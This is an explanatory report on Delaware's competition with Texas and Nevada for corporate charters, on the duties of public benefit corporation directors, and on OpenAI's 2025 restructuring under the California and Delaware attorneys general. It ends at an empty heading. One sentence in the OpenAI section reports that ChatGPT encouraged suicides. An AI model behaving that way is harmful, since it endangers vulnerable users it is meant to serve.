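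Nevada had excused directors and officers from most damages since 2001. Assembly Bill 239, which its governor signed on 30 May 2025, limits the duty of controlling shareholders, defined as those with the votes to elect a majority of the board. Their only duty is not to use undue influence to make directors or officers breach their own duties for the controller's benefit and at other shareholders' expense. The law presumes that a controller has met this duty if a committee of disinterested directors approves the transaction. Companies can also choose to have judges decide internal disputes without juries, as in Delaware. Nevada's legislature has started to amend the state constitution to create a business court with appointed judges, but the amendment still needs a second vote in 2027 and a referendum in 2028.

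In the earlier example, all three states would now be fairly welcoming to the founder. Delaware would require approval by a sound committee or an informed shareholder vote, or else proof that the price was fair. A plaintiff in Nevada would have to show that the founder had pushed the directors into breaching their duties. In Texas, the other shareholders might not own enough stock to sue on the company's behalf.

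Delaware still differs substantially from Texas and Nevada. In *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt (2025) write that investors widely saw Texas's ownership thresholds as unfavourable to shareholder rights. They work for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investment funds on how to vote. They quote a US stakeholder who suggested that states "might confuse management friendly policies with business friendly policies".

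### How many companies left

In *DExit* (2025), Gaurav Jetley and Nick Mulford of the consultancy Analysis Group counted completed moves by listed companies worth more than $250 million, excluding moves that were part of a merger. They found that Delaware gained four companies in 2022 and 2023 and lost eleven between January 2024 and June 2025. In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo and colleagues counted proposals through the end of 2025 and included smaller companies.

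| Count | Period | Leaving Delaware | Moving to Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetley and Mulford, completed moves | 2022–2023 | 1 | 5 |
| Jetley and Mulford, completed moves | January 2024 – June 2025 | 16 | 5 |
| Nolledo and colleagues, proposals | January – June 2025 | 18 | 8 |
| Nolledo and colleagues, proposals outside mergers | July – December 2025 | 10 | 2 |

Large companies moved to Delaware slightly faster after the Tesla ruling than before it, with five arriving in eighteen months compared with five in two years. Delaware went from a net gain to a net loss because departures rose from one in two years to sixteen in eighteen months.

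The direct cost to the state was small. Eleven companies paying the top rate of $250,000 each would have brought in $2.75 million a year, about 0.2% of the franchise tax on corporations. Since the sum was so small, the legislators who rewrote the law must have feared that many more companies would follow, or that legal work would leave with them.

Ten of the sixteen companies that left had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. Most large American companies have no such shareholder, so companies with one were heavily overrepresented. Jetley and Mulford call these companies controlled under SB 21, but the statute counts a shareholder with less than half the votes as controlling only if that shareholder also has power over management. On the other hand, Tesla counts as uncontrolled under their threshold, although Musk started the exodus after a judge found that he controlled it.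 Either way, the pattern fits Cary's argument, because the people who gained most from weaker duties moved their companies first, and several of them said they wanted fewer lawsuits.

After SB 21, the share of moves made by companies with controlling shareholders fell from 55% in the first half of 2025 to 29% in the second. Delaware may have given controllers what they wanted, but the 29% represents only about five companies, so chance could account for much of the fall.

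Jetley and Mulford also mention MercadoLibre, an online retailer that withdrew a proposal to move from Delaware to Texas, as a possible sign that SB 21 was working. The dates don't support this, because MercadoLibre made the proposal on 28 April 2025, a month after SB 21 became law. It dropped the proposal in June without giving a reason.

Companies continued to leave Delaware in 2026. In June, Dell's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). ExxonMobil also moved its incorporation to Texas, but from New Jersey, where its predecessor Standard Oil had incorporated in the nineteenth century, so its move was not a departure from Delaware.

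### New companies

Established companies that move are a small part of the market. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the larger companies that went public in each year from 2022 to 2024 were Delaware corporations, but only 75% in the first half of 2025. The law professors Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman put the figure for all of 2025 at 61.8%, compared with a historical mean near 87%, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026).

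Such figures differ partly because they cover different companies. Analysis Group leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, and small companies are more likely to choose Nevada.

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) make an even larger difference. These are shell companies that raise money from the public to buy a private business, and most of them incorporate in the Cayman Islands. By Edwards's figures for the first half of 2026, Delaware companies made up 67% of initial public offerings excluding SPACs and 28% including them (Jenkins 2026, *IPOs*). Texas ranks first by money raised, almost entirely because of SpaceX.

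Delaware's share has also been well below the 87% mean before. Bebchuk and Cohen found that, on their definition, it had 68% of the companies that went public between 1996 and 2000. Founders also usually choose a state years before they go public, so much of the drop in 2025 may reflect choices made before the Tesla ruling. If that ruling did turn founders away from Delaware, more of the effect should appear among companies that go public later this decade.

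Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, looked instead at every new corporation, most of which will never sell shares to the public. Delaware chartered an average of about 1,090 a week from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 it chartered 309 more a week, while the rest of the country had no statistically significant increase. Delaware's increase comes to about 16,000 companies a year. Even if each paid only the minimum franchise tax of $175, they would bring in $2.8 million, roughly what Delaware lost on the eleven large companies.

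The increase began before SB 21 became public, so the bill can't have caused all of it. Verstein suggests that Donald Trump's election may have played a part, but doesn't settle on a cause. His figures rule out a general move away from Delaware in 2025. They don't show that founders approve of SB 21, which doesn't affect most new corporations because they have no minority shareholders.

Stephen Bainbridge of UCLA concluded in *DExit Drivers* (2025) that the departures posed little serious threat to Delaware. Edwards and Chatman agree with much of his analysis but think several of Delaware's advantages have weakened since he wrote. They point to Delaware's falling share of initial public offerings, the new business court in Texas, Nevada's plans for its courts, and the 2025 departure of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that urged others to leave too. The firm's advice could matter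 more than its own move, because start-ups often incorporate in states whose law their investors already know.

### A tax that never ends

Edwards and Chatman's main addition to Bainbridge's account concerns the franchise tax. A corporation can exist for ever and owes the tax every year, so they compare it to a perpetuity, a stream of equal payments with no end. The value today of such a stream is:

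present value = yearly payment ÷ discount rate

At a discount rate of 8%, a tax of $250,000 a year forever is equivalent to a single payment of $3.125 million today ($250,000 ÷ 0.08). At 5% the figure is $5 million, and at 10% it is $2.5 million. A company can normally deduct what it pays Delaware from its federal taxable income, which at the federal rate of 21% reduces the $3.125 million to about $2.5 million.

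TripAdvisor told its shareholders that it had paid Delaware $250,725 for 2022 and would pay Nevada $1,725 a year. The saving of $249,000 a year, worth about $3.1 million before income tax, would pay for a lot of legal work on the move to Nevada.

A tax saving of $3.1 million is 0.3% of the value of a company worth $1 billion. If the new state's law made investors value the company half a percent less, shareholders would lose more than they saved. For a company worth $100 billion, the saving is 0.003% and can hardly be the real reason for moving. The tax argument is therefore strongest for medium-sized listed companies, which pay the top rate or close to it but aren't valuable enough for the tax to be trivial.

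A company could instead stay in Delaware and cut its tax by authorising fewer shares. Under the share-based method described earlier, the tax falls below $200,000 only when the charter authorises fewer than about 23.5 million shares. Most large companies have far more than that outstanding, so they would have to merge their existing shares into fewer, more valuable ones, and would have less room to issue new stock to raise money.

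Texas has its own franchise tax, based on the business a company does there, and reincorporating doesn't change it. A Dallas company incorporated in Delaware pays both states' taxes. It has to decide whether Delaware's law is worth the extra $250,000, now that it could use a local business court at no additional cost.

Every shareholder gains from a lower tax bill in proportion to their shares, while fewer lawsuits help managers and controlling shareholders most. A proposal to reincorporate combines the two, and shareholders have to accept or reject them together, as in Bebchuk's theory. In the first half of 2025, 45% of proposals mentioned taxes and fees, and 38% mentioned the risk of litigation.

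### Whose votes carried the moves

Winter expected investors to punish managers who chose bad law. If he was right, shareholders who have no special benefit to gain should reject moves that would hurt them. Total support for a proposal doesn't show whether they did, because it includes the controller's own votes. One can remove those votes with a simple formula:

other shareholders' support = (total support − controller's share) ÷ (1 − controller's share)

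Average support in the first half of 2025 was about 81%. If a controller with 65% of the votes got that result, only 46% of the other shareholders' votes (16 of 35 percentage points) were in favour, so those shareholders alone would have rejected the move.

AMC Networks and Madison Square Garden Sports, both controlled by the Dolan family, moved from Delaware to Nevada on the family's votes, without the support of a majority of unaffiliated shareholders. Two other Dolan companies, Madison Square Garden Entertainment and Sphere Entertainment, did get that majority. The controller's votes also decided the outcome at TripAdvisor. Dropbox and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase held no shareholder meeting because written consent from their controlling shareholders was enough.

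Substantial evidence also supports Winter's side. In the second half of 2025, every move by a company with a significant or controlling shareholder won a majority of the unaffiliated votes. At Dillard's, a department store chain that moved to Texas and adopted its ownership thresholds, about 76% of the unaffiliated votes were in favour. Tesla's move to Texas required approval from a majority of disinterested shareholders and received it. Dell's move won 97% of the votes. Michael Dell has a large share of the votes, but even if insiders had cast three-quarters of the total, 88% of the rest would have been in favour.

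A company without a controlling shareholder has to persuade its outside shareholders to approve a move, and some have failed. In July 2026, Texas Capital, a Dallas bank, was preparing to ask its shareholders for a second time to approve a move from Delaware to Texas (Kline, 2026, *Why one bank is determined to reincorporate in Texas*). Four proposals to move to Nevada failed in the second half of 2025. Three of them needed a majority of all outstanding shares, including shares that weren't voted. If turnout is 60%, such a proposal needs 83% of the votes cast, so these three may have failed as much because of apathy as opposition.

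The votes therefore support Winter's view where outside shareholders had the final say, and Cary's where a controller could overrule them. A yes vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because shareholders may have preferred the package to the status quo for its tax saving, or may not have wanted to defy a founder they depended on. They weren't asked whether they would prefer the tax saving without the limits on lawsuits.

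### The Texas election

On 3 November 2026 Texas voters elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, and gave Democrats a majority in the state House. They also replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the state's business court. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a column by Justin Fox of Bloomberg, argues that the election results will strengthen Delaware. Companies that moved to Texas expecting friendly courts now face new appeal judges and have very little precedent to guide them.

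The 2025 laws are safe for now. Republicans still control the state Senate, so Democrats can't repeal them on their own, and the Texas Supreme Court still has a Republican majority. The ten business court judges keep their seats until 2028, when Hinojosa will choose who serves next. The incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, is a Democrat who has practised commercial law and promised to scrutinise Musk's business dealings in particular.

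Fox bases his argument on Romano's theory that Delaware's need for charter revenue keeps it loyal to the companies it charters. Texas earns so little from incorporations that its accounts don't list the revenue separately, so a new majority could change the law with little effect on the budget. Theories that explain charter competition by tax revenue also don't easily explain why Texas entered. Kahan and Kamar's emphasis on politics fits better, because Texas began competing when its leaders wanted to, and later leaders may lose interest.

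Hinojosa would gain little from driving companies away, and Texas business lawyers of both parties benefit from the new courts. KTRH's *Will Ya'll Street Remain Competitive After Democratic Gov. Gina Hinojosa Takes Over?* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen listed companies have moved to the new Texas Stock Exchange since July, although a company can list its shares there without becoming a Texas corporation. Still, a company that reincorporated in Texas for predictable law now has to wait for the new appeal judges to interpret an eighteen-month-old statute.

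## What a public benefit corporation's directors owe, and who can sue them

Since 2024, legislators in Delaware, Texas and Nevada have been changing what directors and controlling shareholders owe to other shareholders. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), directors must also consider people who aren't shareholders. Delaware created the form in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules for PBCs in eight short sections of the state's General Corporation Law (361 to 368), and ordinary corporate law governs everything else.

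### Three interests and a lenient test

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders. Section 365 requires the board to balance three things:

1. the shareholders' financial interests
2. the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects
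3. the public benefit named in the charter

The statute doesn't rank the interests that directors must balance. Suppose an AI developer's charter commits it to developing AI safely, and its board must decide whether to delay a product for six months of extra testing, at a cost of $1 billion. The board could delay for safety, or go ahead to benefit shareholders and the customers who want the product. A court would normally accept either decision, because directors meet their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

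An ordinary company's board could probably delay the product too, by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run. PBC status matters when directors can't make that argument, because it lets them give up profit for the mission, though it rarely requires them to.

Under Section 365, owning the company's shares also doesn't in itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director with $1 billion in stock can therefore count as disinterested when choosing between profit and safety. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict don't act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the three interests, at least under the rules on damages and legal costs. If the charter also has the usual clause freeing directors from damages for carelessness, a shareholder who proves that such directors ignored the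 mission may get a court order, but not money from them.

Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Someone injured by an unsafe product can still sue the company under ordinary tort law, but can't sue the directors for giving safety too little weight when they balance it against other interests.

A PBC must report to its shareholders on its mission at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI developer could aim to publish twenty papers on safety, publish them and report success, whatever effect its products had. A charter or bylaw can require the company to report yearly, make its reports public or get outside certification, but the statute doesn't require any of these.

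### Two per cent or two million dollars

Under section 367, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Alone or together, they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. If all shares are worth the same, the rule works out as follows:

| Company | Stake needed to sue | Share of the company |
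|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, worth $500 billion | $10 billion | 2% |
| Listed, worth $500 billion | $2 million | 0.0004% |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

Going public would therefore make the required stake in the $500 billion company 5,000 times smaller. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti 2026) gives June 2026 valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $840 billion for OpenAI, so 2 per cent stakes would be worth $19.3 billion and $16.8 billion. In November, Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, according to a *Financial Times* headline on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

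While a company is unlisted, its founders can largely choose who will be able to sue them over the mission, because they decide which investors to let in. An investor with $10 billion at stake can often put pressure on the board without suing, and smaller investors must join with others to hold enough shares to sue. Once the company goes public, the founders lose most of this control, because a single wealthy shareholder can buy enough shares to sue.

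But the $2 million threshold is far higher than the requirement for a derivative suit against an ordinary Delaware company, which is a single share. Richard Tornetta, who challenged Elon Musk's pay with nine Tesla shares, could not have sued a PBC for neglecting its mission unless other shareholders had joined him. The threshold is low compared with the 3% of shares that Texas lets listed companies require.

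Members of the public have to become shareholders or persuade shareholders to sue. A campaign group could raise $2 million and buy stock in a listed AI developer. But section 367 keeps the other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the decision, so the group would have to invest before the board did anything wrong. Most other shareholders have little reason to pay for a suit, because winning it might lower the value of their shares.

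### The first court ruling

The Court of Chancery first ruled on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026. Until then there had been no direct case law on PBCs, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, had to have $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its shares offered it $20 million. They also held nearly $109 million of its debt and wanted the right to convert that debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, although a 2021 funding round had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of independent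 directors approved the deal without one. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock then sued the committee and the funds.

When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best price for shareholders, and judges examine whether they acted reasonably. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that directors of a PBC don't have to put price first, because that would conflict with their duty to balance three interests. He left open whether judges should still examine the reasonableness of the directors' conduct, because the shareholders would lose the case either way.

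The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and not grossly negligent. Their complaint that it hadn't searched hard enough for a better deal concerned only one of the three interests. Cook took the "ordinary, sound judgment" test to rule out only waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. MPower had received money it badly needed, so he dismissed the case.

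PBC status thus helped directors defeat a complaint about money. The ruling is less useful for predicting how a court would treat a board that abandoned its mission, because the plaintiffs never accused MPower of failing its students. They argued in a later brief that the committee hadn't balanced anything, but they had left this out of their complaint and hadn't asked for the company's records before suing.

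Future boards can guard against that argument by recording in the minutes that they considered all three interests. SB 21 limits most records requests to formal documents, so a shareholder who suspects that the discussion was a formality will find it hard to get evidence.

Section 365 also protected the funds. It treats directors who pass its test as having met their duties, so nobody can be liable for helping them breach those duties. Cook contrasted this with the safe harbours in SB 21, which bar remedies against directors and controllers but may still allow claims against those who helped them. He ruled as a trial judge, and the plaintiffs had conceded a great deal, so a higher court could still read the test more strictly.

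### Delaware's lighter version

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and more than forty states now have one, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026). Many states based theirs on a model law from B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies as "B Corps". A company can earn that certification without becoming a benefit corporation.

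Companies under the model law must pursue a general public benefit as well as any specific one they choose. The Illinois General Assembly defined general public benefit as a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, assessed against a third-party standard. Rhode Island's version (Trellis, *Preparation of annual benefit report*) requires a yearly report that measures the company's overall performance against such a standard and describes anything that hindered it. A bill introduced in Montana in 2013 (Montana Legislature, *HB 534*) made failure to deliver or post the yearly report a ground for suing.

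Delaware's 2013 statute required less. A company could pursue one narrow benefit, judge its own progress, and report only to its shareholders, every two years. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) calls these provisions "less onerous".

The model law is stricter mainly about what a company must promise and disclose. Companies choose the outside standard themselves, at least in Rhode Island. Under the *B Lab Statutory Model*, the only way to sue over the mission is through a "benefit enforcement proceeding", and the company never owes money damages for failing to pursue it.

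### Easier to adopt and easier to drop

Delaware at first made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. In 2013, the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* required approval from 90% of every class of shares, including non-voting shares. It also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who hadn't voted for the change, which let them demand cash for their shares at a fair value set by a court.

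Two years later, the legislature made it easier to adopt or drop PBC status (Williams, 2015, *Amendments to the DGCL*). Adoption then required a vote of two-thirds of the voting stock, according to a Wolters Kluwer summary. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) reduced the vote required to adopt or drop the status to a majority.

| | 2013 | 2015 | 2020 |
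|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to become a PBC | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of voting stock | Majority of voting stock |
| Vote to stop being one | Two-thirds of every class | Two-thirds of voting stock | Majority of voting stock |
| Appraisal rights on becoming a PBC | Yes | Yes, but not at most listed companies | No special right |
| Suits subject to the ownership threshold | Derivative suits | Derivative suits | All suits over the balancing duty |
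| Unconflicted failure to balance | Charter may excuse it | Charter may excuse it | Excused unless the charter says otherwise |

Suppose a founder owns 55% of a PBC's voting shares, and an early investor who cares about the mission owns all the non-voting shares, which form a single class. Under the 2013 law, the investor could have stopped the founder from dropping the mission. From 2015 the founder would have needed support from other shareholders with about 12% of the votes, but not the investor's consent. Since 2020 the founder's votes alone have been enough once the board proposes the change.

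Making it easier for companies to become public benefit corporations was well justified. Under the 90% rule, holders of little more than a tenth of any class of shares could block a conversion by not voting. According to a commentary on JD Supra, appraisal rights may also have deterred companies that couldn't afford to pay dissenting shareholders in cash.

It is harder to argue that making PBC status easier to drop helps the mission. Delaware could have lowered the vote needed to adopt the status and kept the two-thirds vote needed to drop it. An easier exit may make companies more willing to become PBCs, but the public has little security if a simple majority of shareholders can cancel the commitment. An investor who bought into a PBC in 2018, relying on the two-thirds rule, lost that protection two years later without a vote. This is another example of Bebchuk's midstream problem, caused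 by the legislature rather than the company's managers.

A company can still write a higher threshold into its charter. LoPucki's account of charter competition predicts this kind of permissive statute. The 2020 changes served managers and majority shareholders most reliably. They also helped companies that wanted to adopt a mission, but weakened the missions of companies that already had one.

Charter competition probably explains some of this, but not through tax revenue. Chen and Mezzanotti counted just over 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Lawyers had a clearer interest, because they could offer the form to their clients. Delaware's bar association proposed the 2020 amendments, according to WSGR's *2020 Delaware Statutory Amendments Reduce Barriers to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2020). Goodwin wrote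 that the amendments confirmed Delaware as the "most friendly jurisdiction" for forming or converting to a PBC.

The amendments didn't lead to a surge in new PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti found that the number formed each year rose until 2020 and then fell modestly. They link the decline to investors' waning interest in social and environmental goals. But the amendments mainly affected existing companies, since the founders of a new one never needed a shareholder vote.

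### What researchers have measured

The Grunin Center couldn't find a public list of Delaware's PBCs. It confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the 13 jurisdictions where it could check the data. More than 3,000 of these were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of the Colorado corporations were in good standing.

Chen and Mezzanotti avoided the problem by searching Delaware's full business register and matching it to records of venture capital investment. They found that 11.2% of PBC start-ups raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware start-ups. Among venture-funded companies that converted to PBC status, nearly 80% did so after their first venture investment, when the investors usually had the power to object. This suggests that most of those investors weren't just accepting the form reluctantly to back a promising company.

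PBC status itself may not have attracted the investment. Venture firms that raised funds with social goals became more likely to invest in PBCs, and investment fell in states that restricted the use of such goals in public pension funds. Chen and Mezzanotti conclude that PBC status helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?* reports an earlier study of 295 Delaware PBCs, which found that venture capitalists invested $2.5 billion in them between 2013 and 2019, at a rate similar to that for conventional companies.

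*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) tracked survival through 2025 among California companies formed in 2012 and 2013, and found slightly lower rates for benefit corporations. Founders who chose the form may also have chosen less profitable businesses, so the difference doesn't show that the form lowered their companies' survival rate.

Researchers can count PBCs' funding and survival fairly easily, but they have much more trouble finding out whether directors put the mission first when it conflicts with profit, because outsiders seldom see the decisions or know what an ordinary corporation's board would have done. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) argues that the statute's default rules undermine its value as a commitment. This argument rests on the terms of the statute rather than on how particular boards behave.

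In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares AI companies with different structures, including Google's ordinary corporation and Anthropic's PBC with its separate trust. She concludes that they all settle conflicts in favour of financial interests, which is a reason to doubt that the legal form changes much. But with so few companies, all competing in the same expensive market, nobody can tell how they would have behaved under another form.

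### What an attorney general can do

Unlike a charity, a PBC has owners, and Delaware left enforcement of its mission to them. The PBC statute gives the attorney general no role. The statute's ownership threshold applies to every type of suit over the balancing duty, with no exception for the state, so an attorney general without shares appears unable to bring one. An attorney general can sue a PBC for deceiving consumers about its mission, but that power also applies to ordinary companies.

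Section 284 of the General Corporation Law gives Delaware's attorney general a more drastic power, which is to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers. Attorneys general rarely use this power, and the courts have treated it as a remedy for sustained fraud or lawbreaking. A board that preferred profit to safety but passed the lenient test in section 365 would have met its duties, so the state would struggle to prove that its decision was an abuse. The state would have a stronger case against a company that adopted a public mission purely to defraud people.

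Revocation would also be a poor way to protect a mission. It would end the corporation's legal existence, and the court could appoint someone to wind up its affairs and sell its assets, perhaps to a buyer with no mission. An attorney general who wanted an AI developer to test its products more carefully would gain little by threatening revocation.

An attorney general has much more influence when a charity controls the PBC, as at OpenAI, because the charitable assets include the charity's shares in the company and its power to choose the board. Delaware bars a nonprofit from merging with a PBC, so a charity can't use a merger to move its assets into a PBC and out of the attorney general's supervision.

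## OpenAI's restructuring and the terms two attorneys general obtained

An attorney general can do little to enforce an ordinary PBC's mission, but could do more in OpenAI's case because a charity controlled the business. The founders incorporated that charity, OpenAI, Inc., as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. It has its main office in California and registered there as an out-of-state nonprofit, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

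### A charity that needed investors

By 2018 OpenAI's board had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that GPT-3 (2020) took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018).

In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company and moved most of its staff and technology there. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive any returns above that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, which warned investors that its duty to the mission came before making a profit.

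The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a group of Californian charities and labour leaders, argued that OpenAI should have notified the state of this transfer of charitable assets. OpenAI replied that it had reported the change, citing a form from November 2020, about twenty months after it announced the new structure. It also said that an independent valuation had found the nonprofit's stake to be worth as much as the assets it transferred.

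In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do so, but nearly all the staff backed Altman, and he returned within days. According to the petition, Microsoft, the largest investor, also threatened the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Investors had given OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. According to the petition, the $6.6 billion they invested in October 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round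 led by the Japanese firm SoftBank.

### Why two states had a say

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

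California's power comes from its charity supervision act, which covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state. The attorney general may investigate whether such a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, and can demand documents and testimony under oath. On 6 December 2024, Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The office asked what those assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

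The petition addressed the possible objection that OpenAI's governance was an internal affair for Delaware alone. It accepted that Delaware law governed matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California had the closer connection to the charitable assets, which OpenAI had built up there. It relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognised an exception to the internal affairs doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

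OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue the point while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general's offices, so no court decided it. The agreement OpenAI eventually signed with California doesn't settle it either. Delaware law defines the directors' duties, but a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the agreement.

Some critics wanted the states to go much further and make OpenAI pay an independent charity for the assets. They cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI answered that the health care cases rested on statutes that didn't apply to it, and that it no longer planned to convert the nonprofit or end the nonprofit's control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both offices to reject even a $100 billion stake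 for the existing nonprofit, arguing that the whole enterprise already functioned as a for-profit.

### From the first plan to the final terms

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware says that this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI also credits talks with both offices, along with advice from civic leaders. But the attorneys general can claim only part of the credit, because OpenAI was also under pressure from others by then. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop the plan and had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, was campaigning against the plan.

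Their influence is easier to see in what changed between May and October:

| | December 2024 plan | OpenAI's position in May 2025 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit alone | The nonprofit alone |
| Sale of the company or change of mission | No veto for the nonprofit | Nonprofit must consent | Nonprofit must consent |
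| Directors' duty on safety | Balance three interests | Balance three interests | Consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Directors who serve only the nonprofit | Not specified | Not specified | One at first, two within a year |

In a letter of 12 May, Not For Private Gain had warned that the PBC's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless its charter said so. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing company already contained such a duty. OpenAI's plan would have ended it, and the October terms preserved it only for decisions about safety and security.

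After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the offices also wrote to OpenAI's board in September that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that they would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis on 27 October, the day it signed the agreement with California.

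### The terms side by side

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out, in the first 21 of its 28 paragraphs, how OpenAI would be organised and supervised. In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI had given his office accurate and complete information. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone.

Delaware published its Statement of No Objection the next day, 28 October 2025, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Jennings's announcement lists eight commitments that she required, and they closely match California's terms:

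| Subject | California memorandum (paragraph) | Delaware's announced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing OpenAI Group's directors | Foundation alone, while it holds Class N stock (2) | Foundation alone |
| Foundation's vetoes | Six kinds of action (7) | Not listed |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors consider only the mission (8) | The same |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Stays with the Foundation and can halt releases (9, 11) | The same |
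| Chair of the SSC | Sits only on the Foundation's board (10) | The same |
| Other separate directors | At least one more within a year (14) | At least two in all within a year |
| Warning of major changes | 21 days' notice of four kinds of change (19) | Advance notice of significant changes |
| Headquarters | Both stay in California (1) | Not listed |

### Control through Class N stock

The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, which would not normally be enough to choose the company's board. A special class of shares, Class N stock, gives it that power. Paragraph 2 preserves the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors for as long as it holds these shares, but leaves the Foundation's board free to give them up.

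Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

1. change its corporate governance guidelines
2. amend the article of its charter that contains the mission
3. sell the company or its material assets
4. issue more Class N stock
5. create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for ordinary Class B stock
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

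The last three items protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Without them, the company could issue new shares with more votes than the Foundation's.

The Foundation can remove directors, but shareholders can too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they can do so by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this against a director who put the mission ahead of their returns. But the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the deal closed. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total. If new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. The Foundation alone would still choose the replacement.

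### Only the mission counts

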